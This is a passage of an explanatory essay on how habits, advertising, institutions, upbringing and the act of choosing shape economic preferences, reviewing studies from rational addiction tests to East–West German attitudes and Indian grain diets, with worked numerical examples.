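Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, the new information about health risks had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent. They say this "blatantly contradicts" the view that most smokers were myopic. It does show that many smokers cared about their future health. But a person can fear lung cancer without realising that smoking this year will make it harder to quit next year, and the assumption that smokers realise this is what distinguishes Becker and Murphy's model from Pollak's.

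People may also differ in how far they look ahead. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) estimated demand separately by age and education and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically. This matters for a theory of how habits begin because people who start smoking young make that decision at the age when they look ahead least.

### The trouble with milk

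Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard equation to Canadian figures for milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes. Milk appeared to be rationally addictive, more so than cigarettes. Since few people struggle to give up milk, the result casts doubt on the test.

A likely cause is that national consumption changes slowly. Suppose milk drinking is not habit-forming, but 90 per cent of any departure from the average carries over to the next year. Consumption in any year can then be predicted well from the years on either side. An ordinary regression would give last year's and next year's consumption a coefficient of about 0.5 each, which looks like a strong habit with perfect foresight. Simulations by Auld and Grootendorst showed that such false results were likely when consumption was highly persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in price was a response to demand. They concluded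 that researchers will often be unable to use such data to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blamed the equation instead of the theory. They derived a different one from the same model, which uses next year's price in place of next year's consumption. In simulations it did not report foresight where there was none. They then applied it to the same Canadian data, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

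| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 (0.10) | −0.09 (0.05) | −0.14 (0.02) |
| Milk | 0.77 (0.16) | −0.48 (0.18) | 0.29 (0.17) |
| Eggs | 0.83 (0.09) | −0.09 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.05) |
| Oranges | 0.75 (0.13) | −0.63 (0.14) | 0.14 (0.12) |

Only cigarette buyers clearly responded to next year's price. The estimates for the other goods are less precise, but they make it unlikely that buyers of any of those goods cut their consumption as much as smokers did. These results answer much of the objection to using the test to detect foresight. They give less support to using it to detect habit, because the estimated effect of past consumption is almost as large for eggs as for cigarettes. Either eggs are nearly as habit-forming as cigarettes for Canadians, or the estimate also reflects other things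 that change slowly, such as diets and the age of the population.

The cigarette result may also have another explanation. Governments often raise tobacco taxes when opinion is turning against smoking, so smoking could fall shortly before the price rose even if no smoker had looked ahead. Sales data can also bias the result in the other direction, because people may stock up before a tax rise and smoke the cigarettes later, which makes sales overstate smoking before the rise.

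### Foresight without self-control

A person can foresee that she is forming a habit and still fail to act on that knowledge. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, kept Becker and Murphy's assumption that people are forward-looking but dropped the assumption that they stick to their plans. The smoker in their model discounts everything in the future by an additional factor, so she is more impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow than when choosing between two later days.

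Suppose a cigarette next Monday would give a smoker 6 units of pleasure and do 10 units of harm afterwards, and she gives half weight to anything in the future. Today she halves both numbers, compares 3 with 5, and plans to refuse. On Monday the pleasure is immediate, so she halves only the harm, compares 6 with 5, and smokes. Ignoring ordinary discounting, the smoker in Becker and Murphy's model would compare 6 with 10 on Monday and refuse as planned.

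The two models lead to different conclusions about taxes. Becker and Murphy's smoker has already taken the harm to herself into account, so a tax that stops her from smoking makes her worse off, and only harm to other people can justify it. A tax could help Gruber and Köszegi's smoker. If it took away 2 units of pleasure, she would compare 4 with 5 on Monday and refuse the cigarette, as she had planned. This counts as help only if we give her plan priority over her later desire for the cigarette, and that choice needs its own defence.

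Sales figures do little to distinguish the two models. The smoker in Gruber and Köszegi's model also responds to announced tax changes, and Dragone and Raggi note that the models' solutions have the same form, so there is no sharp test between them. The case for taxing smokers for their own good therefore depends on whether their preferences are time-inconsistent, which their response to prices does not reveal.

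Researchers can test for self-control problems by offering people a way to limit their own future choices. A person who expects to break her plan may want such a limit, but it is no use to someone who always follows her plan. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this idea in *Digital Addiction*, a randomised experiment on phone use. They paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and they let some participants set limits on their own future screen time. The paid participants still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests habit. Participants who could set limits also used their phones less, which suggests self-control problems, and the researchers attributed part of social media use to such problems.

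This evidence is more direct than national sales figures because the experimenters changed the incentives themselves, and no drift in public opinion could be confused with that change. But the limits can be interpreted in more than one way. Some participants may have used them as a reminder of how long they had been scrolling, or set them because the study seemed to expect it. The share of use attributed to self-control also depends on the model used to calculate it.

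### Whether the taste itself changed

In the models of Pollak, Becker and Murphy, and Gruber and Köszegi, past consumption affects how much a person wants a cigarette now. An economist may call that effect a new taste or a larger stock of capital. The first two models differ in how far ahead the smoker looks, and the third differs from both in how well she keeps to her plans, but none of these differences concerns taste.

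The Pollak example shows how easily a habit can be mistaken for a fixed taste. Once that smoker settles down, she spends 40 of her 100 on cigarettes whatever the price, buying 4 packs at 10 or 2 packs at 20. An economist who saw only these settled purchases could describe her with an unchanging utility function that gives cigarettes a weight of 40 per cent and contains no habit. But a newcomer with the same habit-forming rule spends only 20 in her first week. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* later showed that such a "long-run utility function" exists only under certain conditions. When it exists, it describes behaviour after the habit has settled, and a person who has not yet started smoking need not share its ranking.

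The phone experiment leaves the same question open. A participant who scrolls less a month after the payments stop may have lost touch with the conversations that made the app enjoyable, discovered she didn't miss it, or come to care less about what her acquaintances are doing. Only the last looks like a change of taste, but her phone would record the same drop in use in all three cases.

Evidence of foresight also can't settle whether tastes are fixed or change, since people can foresee changes in their own tastes. Someone may refuse a first cigarette because she expects she would come to love smoking.

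## Advertising and the shaping of demand by sellers

A smoker builds her habit by smoking, but cigarette companies also advertise to make her want to smoke. If sellers help form the wants their goods satisfy, it is less clear that satisfying those wants does people any good.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

*The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1958) argues that in a rich society many wants depend on production. People want things because their neighbours have them, and firms advertise to create new desires. Galbraith called this the dependence effect and used it against the belief that rich countries still urgently need to produce more. The usual defence of that belief is that people want more goods, and economists support it by declining to rank wants. Galbraith answered that this defence works only if wants arise independently of production.

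Galbraith accepted that a want could have a frivolous or even immoral origin and still deserve satisfaction, but he rejected using a want to justify the same production that had created it. He illustrated this with a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Anyone would have reason to help him find the goods, however odd. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them to greater efforts, getting rid of some demons might help him more than finding more goods.

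He cautiously concluded from this that economists can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher. His bolder conclusion was that a substantial part of output would have no utility without the effort to create demand for it. This goes too far, because people who now want these goods may still get something from having them, even if they might never have missed them had nobody taught them to want them.

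Galbraith's main evidence that advertising creates wants was the amount firms spend on it, which a later edition put at about $110 billion for 1987. Such spending shows that firms expect advertising to be profitable, but not that people want more in total. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, notes that Alfred Marshall had already distinguished advertising that informs buyers from "combative" advertising, which takes them from a rival. Two soap makers can spend millions trying to win each other's customers without people buying any more soap.

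### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them. He thought innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself". Schools set out to give children a taste for literature, and few people think the taste worthless because a teacher created it.

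Galbraith denies the economists' premise that wants are independent of production. Hayek largely agrees with him on this, but rejects his further premise that a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.

Hayek also rejected the suggestion that producers decide what people want. Each producer tries to, but so do its rivals, and buyers are also strongly influenced by one another. Advertising is therefore only one of the influences on people's tastes, and everyone can still choose among the competing offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine wants. So his reply is weaker where one seller controls much of what a person sees, as might happen with advertising inside a chatbot.

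The example of literature refutes the claim that only original wants matter, but it does not restore the defence of production that Galbraith attacked. A child who learns to enjoy novels may gain a great deal from them, while a man who learns to be ashamed of his old car may be no happier with a new one than he was before the shame. Both wants are learned and both lead to a purchase, so we need evidence besides the purchase to tell whether the buyer is better off. That is enough to support Galbraith's cautious conclusion.

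### Advertising as a lower price

Stigler and Becker opposed Galbraith from another direction. They argued that economists need not suppose that advertising changes tastes at all. In their account of household production, someone who buys *x* units of an advertised good gets

*Z* = *g*(*A*)*x*

units of a commodity such as health or prestige, where *A* is the amount of advertising and *g* is the amount of the commodity she gets from each unit of the good. The shadow price of the commodity is the market price divided by *g*. More advertising raises *g*, though by less and less, and so lowers the shadow price.

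Suppose a face cream costs 10 a jar and each jar gives one unit of protection against ageing. An advertisement recommends applying it at night and promises a quarter more protection per jar. This raises *g* from 1 to 1.25, and the shadow price of protection falls from 10 to 8. If the *Z*th unit of protection is worth 15 − 0.5*Z* to a buyer, she wants 10 units at the old shadow price and 14 at the new one. She therefore buys 14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 jars instead of 10. The advertisement has increased her demand for the cream without changing how much she values protection.

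The seller may prefer to raise the price of a jar. In Stigler and Becker's main case, many other products serve the same purpose, so competition keeps the price of the commodity at 10. If each jar yields 1.25 units of the commodity, the seller can charge 12.50 a jar, because 12.50 ÷ 1.25 = 10. In the usual theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising. Stigler and Becker concluded nearly the opposite, that firms may have more reason to advertise when the market for the commodity is more competitive. When demand is very elastic, supplying more of the commodity hardly lowers its price, so the seller keeps most of the benefit. This prediction makes the theory more than a change of vocabulary, although they admit in a footnote that the prediction may fail if competition makes it harder for a firm to set its product apart.

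The advertisement need not be true for this to work. Stigler and Becker write that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more of the commodity from each unit of the good, and that the knowledge advertising produces may be "real or fancied". The table shows how much the truth of the advertisement matters to the buyer of face cream. Her net benefit is the value to her of the protection she actually gets, minus what she pays.

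| | Jars bought | Net benefit if the advice works | Net benefit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advertisement, price 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| After the advertisement, price 10 | 11.2 | 49 | 24.6 |
| After the advertisement, price 12.50 | 8 | 25 | 4 |

An economist who knows what a buyer believes can predict her purchases perfectly, because she buys the same number of jars whether or not the advice works. But if he also uses her beliefs to measure her welfare, he will estimate her net benefit at 49 when it may be 24.6, or at 25 when it may be 4. A false belief reduces her benefit only slightly if the price stays at 10, since she buys just a little too much, but she loses most of her benefit once the seller charges for an improvement that doesn't exist.

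This failure arises without any change in her tastes, because her purchases depend on what she believes the shadow price is, while her welfare depends on the true shadow price.

Buyers can soon discover false claims about some products, such as a drink that tastes bad, but they can hardly test a cream that promises younger skin in twenty years. If most advertisements were for good products, buyers who trusted advertisements would usually be right. Bagwell reviewed studies of advertising and quality and found no strong support for a systematic positive relationship between them, though he thought one more likely where advertisements give direct information about the product.

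Prestige is a harder case, because advertising a product as prestigious can make it so. If everyone has seen the campaign for a piece of jewellery, the person who wears it may actually gain standing. But part of that gain may come at the expense of people who wear something else, and the wearer's demand does not reflect their loss.

### Judging by the tastes before and after

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, assumed that advertising does change tastes and asked whether firms do too much of it. To avoid favouring either set of tastes, they did the calculation with people's preferences from before the advertising and again with those from after it, and got the same answer both times.

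Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a monopolist who sells perfume. Each bottle costs him 4 to make, and buyers will pay 24 − *Q* for the *Q*th bottle. He earns the most by selling 10 bottles at 14 each. An advertising campaign would cost him 20 and add 2 to what buyers will pay for every bottle. With the campaign, he sells 11 bottles at 15 each. His profit before advertising costs rises from 100 to 121, so he gains 1 after paying for the campaign.

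Apart from the campaign itself, the only real change is one more bottle of perfume. By the old tastes that bottle is worth 13.5, and it cost 4 to make, a gain of 9.5. By the new tastes it is worth 15.5, a gain of 11.5. Neither gain covers the 20 that the campaign cost. The monopolist still profits because he collects 1 more on each of the 10 bottles he was selling anyway, but this only moves money from the buyers to him.

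For a small increase in advertising, the change in total welfare is therefore roughly

Δ*W* ≈ ΔΠ − *Q*Δ*P*,

where ΔΠ is the change in profit, *Q* the quantity already sold and Δ*P* the rise in price. At the level of advertising that maximises profit, slightly more or less advertising hardly changes profit, so ΔΠ is about zero. If advertising raises the price, the monopolist would then increase total welfare by advertising a little less. Dixit and Norman extended the analysis to markets with several firms and again found that the market produced too much advertising of this kind.

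The result depends on advertising raising prices. Bagwell found mixed evidence on whether it does, and an advertisement that tells people where a product is cheap may well lower them.

In a comment on the paper, Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected to how Dixit and Norman measured welfare. They argued that an advertised product may give its buyers something extra, such as social prestige. If so, the campaign also made each of the first 10 bottles worth 2 more to buyers. Dixit and Norman's method ignores this gain because it uses the same tastes to value purchases before and after the campaign. The table compares their two calculations with one that uses the old tastes for the old purchases and the new tastes for the new ones.

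| Tastes used to judge the change | Buyers | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | −11.5 | +1 | −10.5 |
| New tastes throughout | −9.5 | +1 | −8.5 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | +10.5 | +1 | +11.5 |

The disagreement is only over the 20 that the campaign adds to the value of the first 10 bottles. In their 1979 reply, Dixit and Norman acknowledged that their calculation leaves this amount out. They had a good reason to omit it, since counting it means comparing a person's satisfaction under one set of tastes with her satisfaction under another, and a demand curve shows only what she would give up for perfume at the time. But if the campaign makes wearing the perfume more enjoyable, omitting this amount ignores most of the benefit.

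Carl Shapiro raised a separate problem in *Advertising and Welfare: Comment* (1980). He accepted the use of tastes after advertising but showed that Dixit and Norman's result can fail when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ann buys the only available bottle of perfume because she values it at 15 and Ben doesn't care for perfume. After a campaign, Ben values it at 25, the price rises to 16, and he buys it instead. Total sales are the same, so a calculation based on total sales shows no benefit to set against the cost of the campaign. But judged by tastes after the campaign, the bottle has gone to someone who values it 10 more than Ann does. Dixit and Norman had in effect assumed that the people who valued the product most after the campaign were already the ones buying it.

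### Advertisements as goods

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoided choosing between a consumer's tastes before and after advertising by putting the advertisement into a utility function that never changes. They treated an advertisement and the product as complements, meaning that more of one makes an additional unit of the other more valuable. A person who buys perfume after seeing a campaign is like someone who buys more bread because she has been given butter. Unlike Stigler and Becker's theory, this one doesn't require the perfume buyer to believe anything about the perfume.

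On this view, the 20 of added value in the perfume example is a real benefit, and the campaign raises welfare by 11.5. The monopolist receives only 1 of that. Had the campaign cost 25, he would not have run it, because he would have lost 4, even though it would have raised total welfare by 6.5. Here a monopolist advertises too little, just as sellers generally undersupply things whose benefits go largely to others. Bagwell shows that a monopolist always advertises too little if advertising is a good and does not raise the product's price. If it does raise the price, he may advertise too little or too much, and Becker and Murphy concluded that which of these occurs depends on several variables.

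An advertisement can be a complement to a product, making the product worth more to a consumer, and still leave her worse off. For example, a woman's well-being, measured in money, might be 10 with her old phone and 12 with a new one, before she pays for it. The new phone costs 3, so she keeps the old one. She then sees an advertisement that makes her dissatisfied, so that she is at 6 with the old phone and would be at 11 with the new one. The new phone is now worth 5 more to her than the old one, so she buys it and ends at 8. She is better off by 2 than if she had seen the advertisement and kept the old phone, but worse off by 2 than if she had never seen it. The example reproduces Galbraith's dependence effect without any change in her tastes.

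Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that most advertising is unwelcome to viewers, so Becker and Murphy's model largely supports Galbraith. Broadcasters have to offer programmes to get people to watch advertisements, and he concludes that most advertisements are "bads", things people accept only if compensated. This is a sensible test, but it can't distinguish an advertisement that makes viewers discontented with what they own from one that merely bores them.

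Becker and Murphy could also reply that viewers choose to accept advertisements in exchange for programmes. If a programme is worth 3 to the woman with the phone, watching it with the advertisement leaves her at 11, more than the 10 she had without either. But this assumes that she foresees how the advertisement will make her feel about her phone. The reply also doesn't apply to advertisements that people can't avoid, such as those on buses, and Bagwell notes that these make excessive advertising more plausible again.

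An economist could not tell these theories apart using the perfume maker's sales records, because under all of them buyers become willing to pay 2 more per bottle.

### Evidence from migrants and television markets

It is easier to measure how far advertising moves demand than whether people benefit from it. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) looked for lasting effects of past experience by studying people who had moved between US states. They matched the packaged goods bought by about 38,000 households with where the members of those households had lived. Migrants find the same products, prices and current advertising as their new neighbours, so if they keep buying the brands that were popular where they came from, their earlier experience is the likely reason.

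When people moved to a new state, about 60 per cent of the gap between the two states' buying patterns closed immediately. The other 40 per cent took more than twenty years to fall by half. If a brand had a 30 per cent share in the old state and 50 per cent in the new one, its share of the average migrant's purchases would rise to 42 per cent at once and still be below 46 per cent two decades later. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that these persistent preferences explained 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares.

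This is strong evidence that brand preferences depend on people's histories, but those histories include more than advertising. A migrant may have grown up with one brand of coffee, bought it for years and seen it advertised every evening. The study shows how long the combined effect lasts, but not how much of it advertising caused.

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman measured how television advertising affected sales of 288 consumer goods brands. They compared how a brand's sales changed in television markets that received different amounts of advertising, allowing for seasonal patterns and lasting differences between stores. They also compared stores on either side of market borders, where shoppers are similar but see different advertisements.

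Advertising had small effects on sales. For the median brand, the long-run elasticity of sales with respect to advertising was about 0.014, so 10 per cent more advertising would raise sales by about 0.14 per cent. The average elasticity was about 0.023, and roughly two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80 per cent of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money.

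These results support Hayek on the question of control, since a firm that gains 0.14 per cent in sales from 10 per cent more advertising is not determining what its customers want. They also weaken Galbraith's argument from the size of advertising budgets, since firms evidently spend a great deal on advertising that does little. But most of these brands were already well known, and another advertisement for a familiar soup may do far less than the campaign that introduced it. Decades of advertising could account for a brand's position even if another month of it added almost nothing. This would fit the slow change that Bronnenberg and colleagues found among migrants.

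Neither study tests Galbraith's larger claim, that advertising as a whole makes people want more goods. Both measure which brands people buy, and a shopper who switches from one ketchup to another may want no more ketchup than before. To test the larger claim, researchers would have to compare the total spending or working hours of people who had seen very different amounts of advertising overall.

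The argument that a monopolist advertises too little assumes that the firm stops when more advertising would no longer raise its profit. Most of the brands in Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman's study of television advertising had gone past that point, so they may have been advertising too much even if viewers enjoyed the advertisements.

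## How institutions, upbringing and the act of choosing shape preferences

People form many of their preferences through everyday contact with others, without anyone trying to sell them something. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, cites research in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food and soap. He compares acquiring a preference to picking up an accent, which people do by living among others, often without meaning to.

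### Changed preferences and changed situations

Bowles describes five ways markets and other economic institutions might affect what people want. They frame choices, so that someone may regard a service she pays for through taxes as an entitlement, but weigh the same service against its price when she buys it. The rewards they offer can affect whether people do an activity for its own sake. They influence who deals with whom and how often, and so whether a reputation for honesty is worth having. The tasks they set affect people's values as well as their skills. Finally, institutions change how children are brought up and whom they learn from. Bowles concedes that few of these effects are supported by evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

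Bowles uses "preference" more broadly than economists usually do, to cover habits and values as well as rankings of options. But he distinguishes a changed preference from a changed situation. Suppose a woman takes a job that pays commission and starts driving hard bargains with customers. The commission is enough to explain this. If she also starts driving hard bargains with her sister over their mother's piano, the commission is not enough to explain that. For Bowles, an institution has changed someone's preferences only if the change helps to explain what she does outside that institution.

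Few studies meet this standard. In an experiment reported in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings, and that market competition made them more opportunistic and less concerned for others. To call this a change of preference, one would want to see the same people treat others worse after the market closed. Bowles himself knew of no evidence that choices people make because of a market's framing persist once the framing is gone. He had better evidence about the effects of tasks. In a 1965 experiment, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and found changes in their attitudes to matters nobody had mentioned, including family life.

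A change might spread in this way partly because people dislike inconsistency between what they do and what they believe. The psychologist Leon Festinger called their efforts to remove it dissonance reduction. He gave the example of a factory worker who becomes a foreman, starts giving orders, and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen. Asking the foreman what happened may not reveal the change because, as Jacobs points out, a person who likes to think of himself as consistent may attribute his new behaviour to changed circumstances when his preferences have changed.

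Bowles also models how a trait spreads from one generation to the next. Suppose a share *p* of the population is ambitious and the rest are easy-going. The number of copies each ambitious person leaves in the next generation is

*r* = 1 + *ασ*(*p* − *k*) + (1 − *α*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂),

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure how well ambitious and easy-going people do. The term *σ*(*p* − *k*) is the pull of conformity, which favours ambition when its share is above *k*, and *α* is the weight of conformity relative to success.

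Suppose ambition becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common, so that easy-going people do better by 2*p* − 1. If children copied only successful people, ambition would settle at 50 per cent, where both types do equally well. But with *α* = 0.5, *σ* = 1 and *k* = 0.4, it settles at 60 per cent, where ambitious people do worse by 0.2 and conformity exactly offsets this. So a trait can remain common even though people who have it do worse, and an institution can alter its share by changing the rewards, who meets whom, or whom children copy.

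### East and West Germany

People may also choose institutions that suit their existing preferences, which makes it hard to show that the institutions formed those preferences. Germany after 1945 is a useful exception, because the Allies' bargaining and the positions of their armies determined the border between East and West. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a household survey to compare people who had lived on either side of it before reunification in 1990. In 1997 and 2002 the survey asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families, the old, the sick, the unemployed and people needing care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision.

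Among people with similar incomes, ages, education and jobs, East Germans in 1997 were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to support state provision, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. It was also much wider among older people, at 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier and 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

An economist who assumes fixed tastes would first try to explain the gap by income, since the East was poorer and gained more from redistribution. Controlling for a household's chance of receiving state benefits hardly changed the gap, while controlling for transfers to the region where people lived reduced it by about a quarter. Income therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it. A stricter test would compare people from East and West who live in the same town and have the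 same earnings and prospects. The closest group to this is East Germans who had moved west. They were still more favourable to the state than West Germans, though much less so than those who stayed in the East. The movers' views may have converged faster, or may have differed from their neighbours' before they left.

Migration also complicates the main comparison. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If they tended to dislike state intervention, the East would look more favourable to it even if nobody's views had changed. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, reply that the gap between East and West grows with time spent under the two regimes, and that individuals' views converged after reunification. The age pattern alone is not decisive, because the oldest East Germans were also the ones who had been free to leave as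 adults. But the gap was also wider among people born between 1946 and 1960 than among the youngest group. Those born between 1946 and 1960 were children in 1961, so their own political views can hardly have decided who stayed.

Information is harder to rule out as an explanation. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine a person's fortunes. Two people who care equally about fairness will disagree about unemployment benefits if one blames the economy for unemployment and the other blames the unemployed. To show that Communism changed tastes as well as beliefs, researchers would need to compare East and West Germans who agree about the causes of poverty and about how well public and private insurance work. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, it would still be an effect of the regime, but on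 beliefs rather than tastes.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap between East and West Germans would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if convergence continued at the same pace. But Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln added answers from 2017 and found that convergence had slowed sharply. On support for the sick, East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely to favour the state, and that gap would take another 98 years to close at the pace since 2002. West Germans had become more favourable to the state on all five questions.

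Upbringing may be one reason. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with at least one parent from the East were more favourable to the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no significant difference once the study accounted for where parents came from. The evidence is suggestive, since there were fewer than 900 respondents. Parents can also pass on beliefs about the economy as easily as a taste for security.

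### Rice and wheat in India

Food is a simpler case, since people know what they are eating. In 1987–88, rural households in West Bengal spent 48 per cent of their food budgets on rice and 5 per cent on wheat. Rural households in Rajasthan, where prices were similar, spent 1 per cent on rice and 30 per cent on wheat. Atkin (2012) calculates in *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India* that the average household in West Bengal would have got 23 per cent more calories by splitting its spending on the two grains as households in Rajasthan did. Around that time, more than half of West Bengal's young children were underweight.

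Atkin argues that adults prefer what they ate as children, and that children eat whatever grows well locally and is therefore cheap. Suppose, in one version of his model, that rice costs half as much per calorie as wheat. The first generation has no favourite and spends half its grain budget on each, so its children eat two calories of rice for every calorie of wheat. If the habit is moderately strong, those children spend 59 per cent of their grain budget on rice as adults, and their own children spend 63 per cent. Over later generations the share approaches two-thirds, even though prices and incomes never change.

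To test this, Atkin compared 77 regions, using surveys that each covered about 80,000 rural households. He defined a region's taste for a food as the part of its budget share that prices and total food spending could not explain. Regions where a food had been relatively expensive in the past had a weaker taste for it later, and tastes tended to favour crops that suited the local land. Controlling for prices and food spending largely rules out current prices and incomes as explanations. But any other regional difference that affects diet, such as the quality of the local rice, will also count as taste unless the researcher measures it.

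Migrants offer a stronger test, as they did for brands in the United States, because they pay the same prices as their neighbours. Indian migrants kept buying the foods of their home states, and so got fewer calories for their money. In *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (2013), Atkin estimated that the worst-affected households would consume 7 per cent more calories if they had their neighbours' preferences. In these households, husband and wife had both migrated to a village where their favourite foods were poor value. The difference between migrants and locals disappeared only after several generations.

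Bowles cites research suggesting that parents pass on very little of their taste in food, and infers that people pick it up from the community around them. Atkin's regional data are consistent with influence from either parents or the community, since both parents and neighbours in Bengal eat rice. The tastes of the migrants' grandchildren are harder to explain by the influence of locals, although the grandchildren may have grown up among other migrants.

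Skill remains a possible explanation. A Bengali cook in Rajasthan may buy rice because she knows twenty ways to prepare it and only one way to make bread. Atkin notes that his model is equivalent to one in which everyone has the same fixed preference for well-prepared food and parents pass recipes to their children. Stigler and Becker would prefer that version. Offering migrants and locals the same ready-cooked dishes would help distinguish skill from taste, because not knowing how to cook the alternatives could not explain why a migrant still chose rice.

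Some predictions are the same whichever version is right. If India removed its internal barriers to trade, each region's favourite grain would tend to become more expensive there, because people elsewhere would start buying it. Atkin estimates that ignoring this link between diet and local crops overstates the short-run nutritional gains from trade. In his model, landless labourers may even eat less, since their wages rise by less than the price of their favourite grain.

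### Whether choosing changes what people want

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate a set of household products, let each of them choose one of two products as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the first ratings had been close. According to Festinger's theory, rejecting something good is uncomfortable, and a person can feel better by deciding that it was not so good after all.

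Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed that the standard design can produce the same result when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each give two records 6 out of 10. In fact, half of them like the first record at 7 and the second at 5, and the other half like them the other way round, but everyone's first ratings were careless. When they choose a record to keep, 80 take the one they like more and 20 take the other by mistake. They then rate both records again, this time accurately. The chosen records now average

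0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6,

and the rejected ones average 5.4. The difference of 1.2 looks like an effect of choosing, but the choice has only revealed a preference that the first ratings missed.

Chen and Risen therefore had some people rate everything twice before choosing. Their choices could not have affected either rating, yet their ratings of the products they later chose and rejected still moved apart. If ratings move apart by 1.8 among people who choose after the first rating but before the second, and by 1.2 in this comparison group, only the remaining 0.6 is evidence that choosing changed preferences.

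Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) removed the problem by using choices that could not reveal a preference. They asked participants to choose between holiday destinations supposedly shown too briefly to read, but the screen had shown only nonsense. Any later change in ratings therefore had to come from participants' belief that they had chosen. Participants rated their supposed choices more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had made the choice for them.

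Adi Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments that avoided the flaw and concluded that choice does change preferences. Chen and Risen's criticism therefore casts doubt on the design of the older experiments and the size of their results, but the basic finding still holds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), an AI alignment paper that reviews research on changing preferences, reports that the effect occurs most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain, and attributes it partly to learning and inference. For example, a woman who can't decide between two records may treat her choice as a clue to which she likes. It is then again unclear whether her taste has changed or her knowledge of it.

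### Orderly choices from arbitrary prices

A person may have no definite valuation of a good until someone asks for one. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy goods such as wine and chocolates at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, though the digits had nothing to do with the goods. Nearly all the students still offered more for the better bottle of wine.

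Suppose one student with a low number values an ordinary bottle at 8 and a rare one at 12, and another with a high number values them at 20 and 30. Both would buy less wine if its price rose, and both value the rare bottle 50% more than the ordinary one. Their choices would pass an economist's tests of consistency, even though how highly they value the wine depends on the number they happened to have. So a fall in demand when prices rise does not show that people had settled preferences before they saw the prices.

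This effect may be small in ordinary shopping. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found only very weak effects with common goods and none with simple lotteries. Shoppers have also usually seen many prices for wine or chocolate, so an arbitrary first price seems more likely to matter for something unfamiliar.

### Choosing an outlook

People sometimes set out to change what they like. Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman (2021) model this in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, where people adopt worldviews that affect how they judge their experiences. It isn't obvious which worldview to use when deciding whether to adopt a new one. In the model, a person gives some weight to her present worldview and some to the one she expects to have, and a trait they call mindset flexibility determines the weights.

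Suppose the concert-goer from earlier examples moves to a town with no concerts and a good football club. By her present outlook a season of football is worth 2. If she became a supporter, it would be worth 8. Let *m* be the weight she gives to her future outlook. In a simplified version of the theory, becoming a supporter makes the season worth

2(1 − *m*) + 8*m* = 2 + 6*m*

to her now. If changing her outlook takes effort that costs her 3, she will do it only when *m* is above 0.5. A completely inflexible person never sees a reason to change, because she judges the supporter she might become by the standards of someone who finds football dull.

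This gives economists a way to describe the deliberate changes that Hirschman thought they had left out. It also explains why two people with the same tastes and opportunities might develop differently. But flexibility is hard to observe, and the woman who now enjoys football may simply have learned the rules. Her new enthusiasm also resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available, so it is debatable how much evidence it provides that the move was good for her.

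### How stable measured preferences are

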